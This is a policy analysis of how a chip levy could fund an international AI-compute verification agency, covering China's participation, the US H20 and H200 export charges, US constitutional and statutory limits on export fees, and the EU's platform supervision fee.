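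One reply is to make paying the levy a condition of buying chips. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let members sell chips and chipmaking equipment only to other members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar plan, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on existing export controls. Both would work well on importers of AI chips such as the United Arab Emirates, but less well on China, which has already lost access to the best chips and is spending heavily to make its own.

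If China did join, the agency could bill it a fixed amount per chip instead of relying on Chinese companies' sales figures, because inspectors at SMIC's factories would already be counting the chips. Beijing would decide whether Huawei or the Chinese treasury paid. The same rule should apply to the United States, because Google's own chips would otherwise escape the levy as easily as Huawei's.

States could also agree that no country pays less than its dues. The agency would add up what the levy had collected from each country, and a government whose companies had paid less than its dues would make up the difference. China would then pay €9.6 million through the levy and €23.6 million from its budget. This brings back the risk of late payment, but for a smaller sum. China would also have less reason to buy chips from outside the system, because its total bill would stay the same.

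If China refused to join, the levy could still be collected elsewhere, but it would fund a much weaker agreement, because the United States would be unlikely to accept limits on its own data centres while China's went unchecked. China's refusal would harm the agency far more than the missing €33.2 million, and no choice of levy could make up for that.

More countries may eventually learn to make advanced chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which a few companies control production is getting shorter. If a levy on ASML's sales started early and collected the cost of future inspections in advance, then by the time a rival produced its own EUV scanners, the agency would already hold the money to inspect most of the machines ASML had sold since the levy began.

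## Legal limits on a chip levy

An international agency has no power to tax companies, so each member state would have to collect a chip levy under its own law. American law matters most, because Nvidia, AMD and most other leading designers of AI chips are American. The US government has charged for chip sales twice, at rates more than a hundred times what verification would need. The arguments about those charges show which kinds of levy American law would allow, though neither charge was meant to pay for inspections.

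### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. It reversed the decision in July but held back the licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump reached a deal on 6 August, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15%. AMD agreed to pay the same share.

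Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* reported at the time that some lawyers at BIS, the export-control agency, learned of the deal from the press. One BIS official noted that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. The charge seems to have rested on little more than an agreement between the president and two companies.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the sales. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, described the bargaining to members of Congress a year later. Trump opened at 50%, and Huang suggested 15% before accepting 25%.

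This time the administration gave the charge a legal form. On 15 January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and a presidential proclamation imposes a 25% tariff on them when they enter.

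The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and government. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that the tariff covers only chips within two narrow ranges of processing speed and memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in one range and AMD's MI325X in the other. A company that imports such chips into the United States and then sells them abroad, for example to a customer in Japan, also has to pay the tariff.

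### Little trade, little money

The government doesn't seem to have published how much it has collected, but the total is probably small. A Wall Street firm expected the 15% share to raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center. But Nvidia later reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for August to October 2025, 15% of which is about $7.5 million.

The H200 has not done much better. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. The United States was thought to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

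The potential sums are much larger. Cameron reports that the Commerce Department has approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. If each chip were worth $30,000 at customs, the tariff would be $7,500 per chip and $4.35 billion in all, about 25 times the yardstick budget. The tariff on about 23,000 chips would cover that budget.

The tariff revenue goes to the US Treasury, and none of it is reserved for enforcement. Mayer Brown expected Congress to give BIS at least $10 million in 2026 to enforce its restrictions on advanced chips. The tariff on about 1,300 H200s would cover that, but BIS gets the same amount whether or not anyone buys the chips.

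### Tariff powers and the licence-fee bar

No court appears to have ruled on either charge. The most complete neutral analysis is the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which examines two statutes and one clause of the Constitution.

The tariff relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this power includes charging fees for import licences. In February 2026 the Court ruled that an economic emergency statute does not authorise tariffs, but it contrasted that statute with Section 232, which does authorise them.

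The legal difficulty is that the chip tariff doesn't seem intended to change imports. The proclamation cites America's dependence on foreign chips but exempts most or all of the chips that Americans use. The chips it does cover would probably never enter the United States if BIS did not require testing there. The administration could reply that manufacturers can avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which would reduce dependence on foreign factories. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some latitude over tariffs.

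The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 poses a more direct problem because it bars any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has only moved collection of the fee from the licensing office to customs. Dong works for an advocacy group that wants companies and states to sue. The counterargument is that the tariff is separate from the licence, because it could apply to a few chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to American-made chips that go to China. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the bar on fees.

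Dong's argument seems stronger to the extent that the tariff's purpose matters, because Trump himself described the payment as the price of permission. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, goes further. *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) reports him saying that Nvidia's general counsel had objected to the H20 payment and that the president then designed a way around the objection. Meeks is a political opponent describing testimony given behind closed doors, so his account of the motive should be treated with some caution.

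Congress could remove both obstacles by passing a law, and a verification levy would need one anyway. The Supreme Court has long distinguished between fees that recover the cost of a particular service, which agencies may charge if a general statute allows it, and charges that raise revenue, which only Congress can impose. If the United States wanted to make proof of payment a condition of exporting chips, the new law would also have to amend the bar on licence fees. That bar would not apply to the same condition on exports of ASML's scanners, which the Dutch government licenses under European rules.

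### The ban on taxing exports

Congress cannot override by statute the Constitution's Export Clause, which reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states, which exported tobacco and rice, insisted on the clause in 1787 because they feared that a northern majority would tax their crops.

The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's ban on taxing exports broadly. It has struck down taxes on bills of lading, the documents that accompany cargo, and on marine insurance for exports, because both burden the act of exporting. But it has upheld a tax on the entire net income of a company that mainly exported, because that tax applied to exporters and other businesses alike.

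Customs collects the 25% tariff on imports, which the Constitution permits, but if the chips enter the country only to be re-exported, the tariff looks like a charge on goods in the course of export. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain. The case against the 15% share was weaker in one respect, because H20s could travel directly from Taiwan to China. Dong notes that some court decisions limit the Export Clause to goods that leave American soil, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

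### The harbour tax

The Export Clause allows user fees, which compensate the government for a service that the exporter uses. The leading case on when a fee becomes a tax is *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court decision.

From 1986 the United States charged shippers a percentage of the value of their cargo to pay for dredging and maintaining harbours. By the 1990s the rate was 0.125%, close to what a chip levy would need. The money went into a trust fund reserved for harbours. A shoe exporter sued for a refund, and the government argued that the charge was a user fee.

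The Court disagreed because the value of a ship's cargo is a poor measure of what the ship needs from a harbour. A ship was charged $125,000 if it carried $100 million of electronics but $12,500 if it carried $10 million of grain, although the channel had to be just as deep. The Court thought a real fee would depend on things like the size of the ship and how long it stayed in port. Although the money was reserved for harbours, the government had to stop collecting the tax on exports. It still collects the tax on imports.

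The Court contrasted this with *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco for domestic sale was taxed and tobacco for export was not, so exporters had to put a 25-cent stamp on each package to show that it was exempt. The stamp cost the same whatever the package's size, and the charge paid for a system that prevented fraud. The Court upheld the charge as a fee.

Lower courts still apply the test strictly. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court struck down a tax of a few cents per barrel on exported crude oil, even though the revenue went to a fund for cleaning up American oil spills, a purpose connected with the taxed industry. The judge who wrote the lead opinion asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it matched the services the exporter received.

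The 25% tariff would do badly on both questions. It is a percentage of the chips' value, and the rate came from haggling between 15% and 50%, not from any estimate of what testing or licensing costs. The administration does not appear to have defended it as a user fee.

### Three levies against the harbour test

Like the harbour tax, a verification levy set at 0.089% of the sale price would not match the cost of the service, because checking a $31,000 chip costs about the same as checking a $15,000 one. Congress therefore could not impose it on chips exported from the United States, though it could impose it on chips that Americans buy or import.

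A fixed charge of $39 per chip, covering five years of inspections in advance, has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. It is the same for cheap and expensive chips, like the tobacco stamp, and Congress could set it from the agency's costs. But it still rises with the quantity exported, as the oil tax did. It may also pay largely for services to others. Inspecting a data centre in Malaysia reassures other governments but does little for the company that shipped the chips, and searching for hidden chips does nothing for honest exporters. The part of the charge most likely to survive is the cost of registering a chip and certifying that it may leave, perhaps a dollar or two.

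The third option is to charge for making the chip, whether or not it is later exported. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld such a tax on filled cheese, which is made with cheaper fat in place of butterfat. A cheesemaker argued that it owed nothing on cheese made under contract for export. The Court held that the tax fell on manufacture, before export began, and applied to all filled cheese alike.

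| Levy | Closest case | Chips exported from the US | Other chips within US reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089% of the price | Harbour tax, 1998 | Unconstitutional | Allowed |
| $39 per chip at sale | Tobacco stamp, 1876; oil tax, 2022 | Doubtful, except for registration costs | Allowed |
| $39 per chip at the factory | Filled cheese, 1904 | Probably allowed | Allowed, with a matching charge on imports |

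All three would need an act of Congress. The charge at the factory is the legally safest, but TSMC packages most AI chips in Taiwan, where only Taiwan's government could impose it. American law would therefore matter mainly for chips finished in American factories. If Taiwan collected the levy on the rest, the agency would lose very little revenue to the Export Clause today. It would lose more if production moved to the United States, as Washington wants.

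### Who would go to court

A charge can survive for years if nobody with the right to sue wants to. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) notes that Nvidia has little reason to challenge the 25% tariff, because it might lose the licences if it won. The only lawsuit CRS mentions came from two Nvidia shareholders, who asked a Delaware court for access to company records rather than an end to the arrangement.

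Dong thinks many others could sue. Huawei now faces more competition in China, American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can buy their own chips, and other buyers may wait longer for chips. States could also claim lost tax revenue. California taxes a share of a company's profit equal to the share of its sales made there. If Nvidia paid Washington $1 billion and made 10% of its sales in California, its taxable profit there would fall by $100 million, and the state would lose about $8.8 million at its 8.84% tax rate. Any plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the payment, rather than some other policy, caused the harm. Several of the companies on Dong's list also depend on Nvidia for chips.

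A verification levy would be easier to challenge than the 25% charge. Companies accepted the 25% because it opened a market that had been closed to them. A levy on every sale would open no new market, and a chip designer could sue for a refund without risking its licences. United States Shoe sued for a refund of a 0.125% charge, and thousands of other exporters filed similar claims.

### Europe's fee on large platforms

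The European Commission already charges technology companies for the cost of supervising them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, it collects an annual fee from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them mainly according to how many users each service has. The estimate for the first round of fees was about €45 million. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit.

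Meta's first bill was about €11 million, roughly the maximum allowed for its 2022 profit of $23 billion. Meta sued, objecting that companies making a loss paid nothing, however many users they had, and left others to cover the difference. TikTok also sued, complaining that the Commission counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled Commission decisions that billed companies for supervision. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but the Court held that the method was essential to the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Court did not object to charging companies for supervision, and it left the decisions in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the error. The Commission called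 the correction purely formal and promised to adopt a delegated act and then new decisions.

A chip agreement could avoid this problem by putting the counting method in the treaty. Chips would also be easier to count than internet users because they have serial numbers. The ceiling on the fee would be a worse model. At 0.05% of profit, Nvidia would have paid about $60 million for the year to January 2026, about a third of the yardstick budget. An AI company that ran a very large data centre at a loss would pay nothing.

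The Commission can bill companies directly because EU treaties give its decisions legal force in every member state. No verification agency would start with that power. The Netherlands also could not put an export duty on ASML's scanners, because only the EU can set customs duties. But European judges distinguish duties from fees in much the same way as American judges. In 1988 the EU's highest court let Germany charge for veterinary inspections of live animals crossing its border, because EU law required the inspections and the charge did not exceed their cost.

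### When the licensing government keeps the money

Critics of the American charges worry more about how the revenue affects licensing decisions than about who collects it. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told Export Compliance Daily that the 15% deal creates "perverse budgetary incentives" to approve sales that undermine national security. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, raised the same concern. His Democratic counterpart at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi, argued that the government should prohibit dangerous sales rather than profit from them.

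Later events give the worry some support. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, says that Kessler sent Nvidia the draft security conditions for H200 sales. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented their position on a call between US government agencies. A verification agency would have to guard against this kind of capture. But regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and the summary doesn't connect the consultation to the 25%.

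Huang also testified that the administration had asked Nvidia to donate towards a new White House ballroom, and that Nvidia donated before the H200 decision, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The timing does not prove that the donation influenced that decision, but it illustrates the Tax Policy Center's warning that companies may use political influence to win better terms when a government can choose which products and producers to charge.

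The government argues that the charge has not replaced security checks. A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). For example, exporters must describe how their customers prevent unauthorised remote access, and shipments to China must stay below half of the computing power sold to American users. Trump defended the H20 sales by saying that the chip was obsolete and China already had an equivalent.

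The approval figures fit either side's argument. By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. An agency that cared only about revenue would have approved more. But BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Nobody has shown that BIS approved a particular licence for the money, although by Trump's account he made the payment a condition of allowing the sales.

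A small verification levy would give governments much less temptation to license more chips. Washington could gain about $7,500 from licensing one more H200, compared with $39 from a levy, which it would have to pass on to the agency. The agreement would still need to settle how governments recover the cost of collecting the levy. EU members keep 25% of the customs duties they collect for the EU budget, which gives them a reason to collect carefully but also lets them earn more when trade grows. A chip agreement could instead pay each government a fixed annual sum, so that licensing another shipment would not increase its payment.
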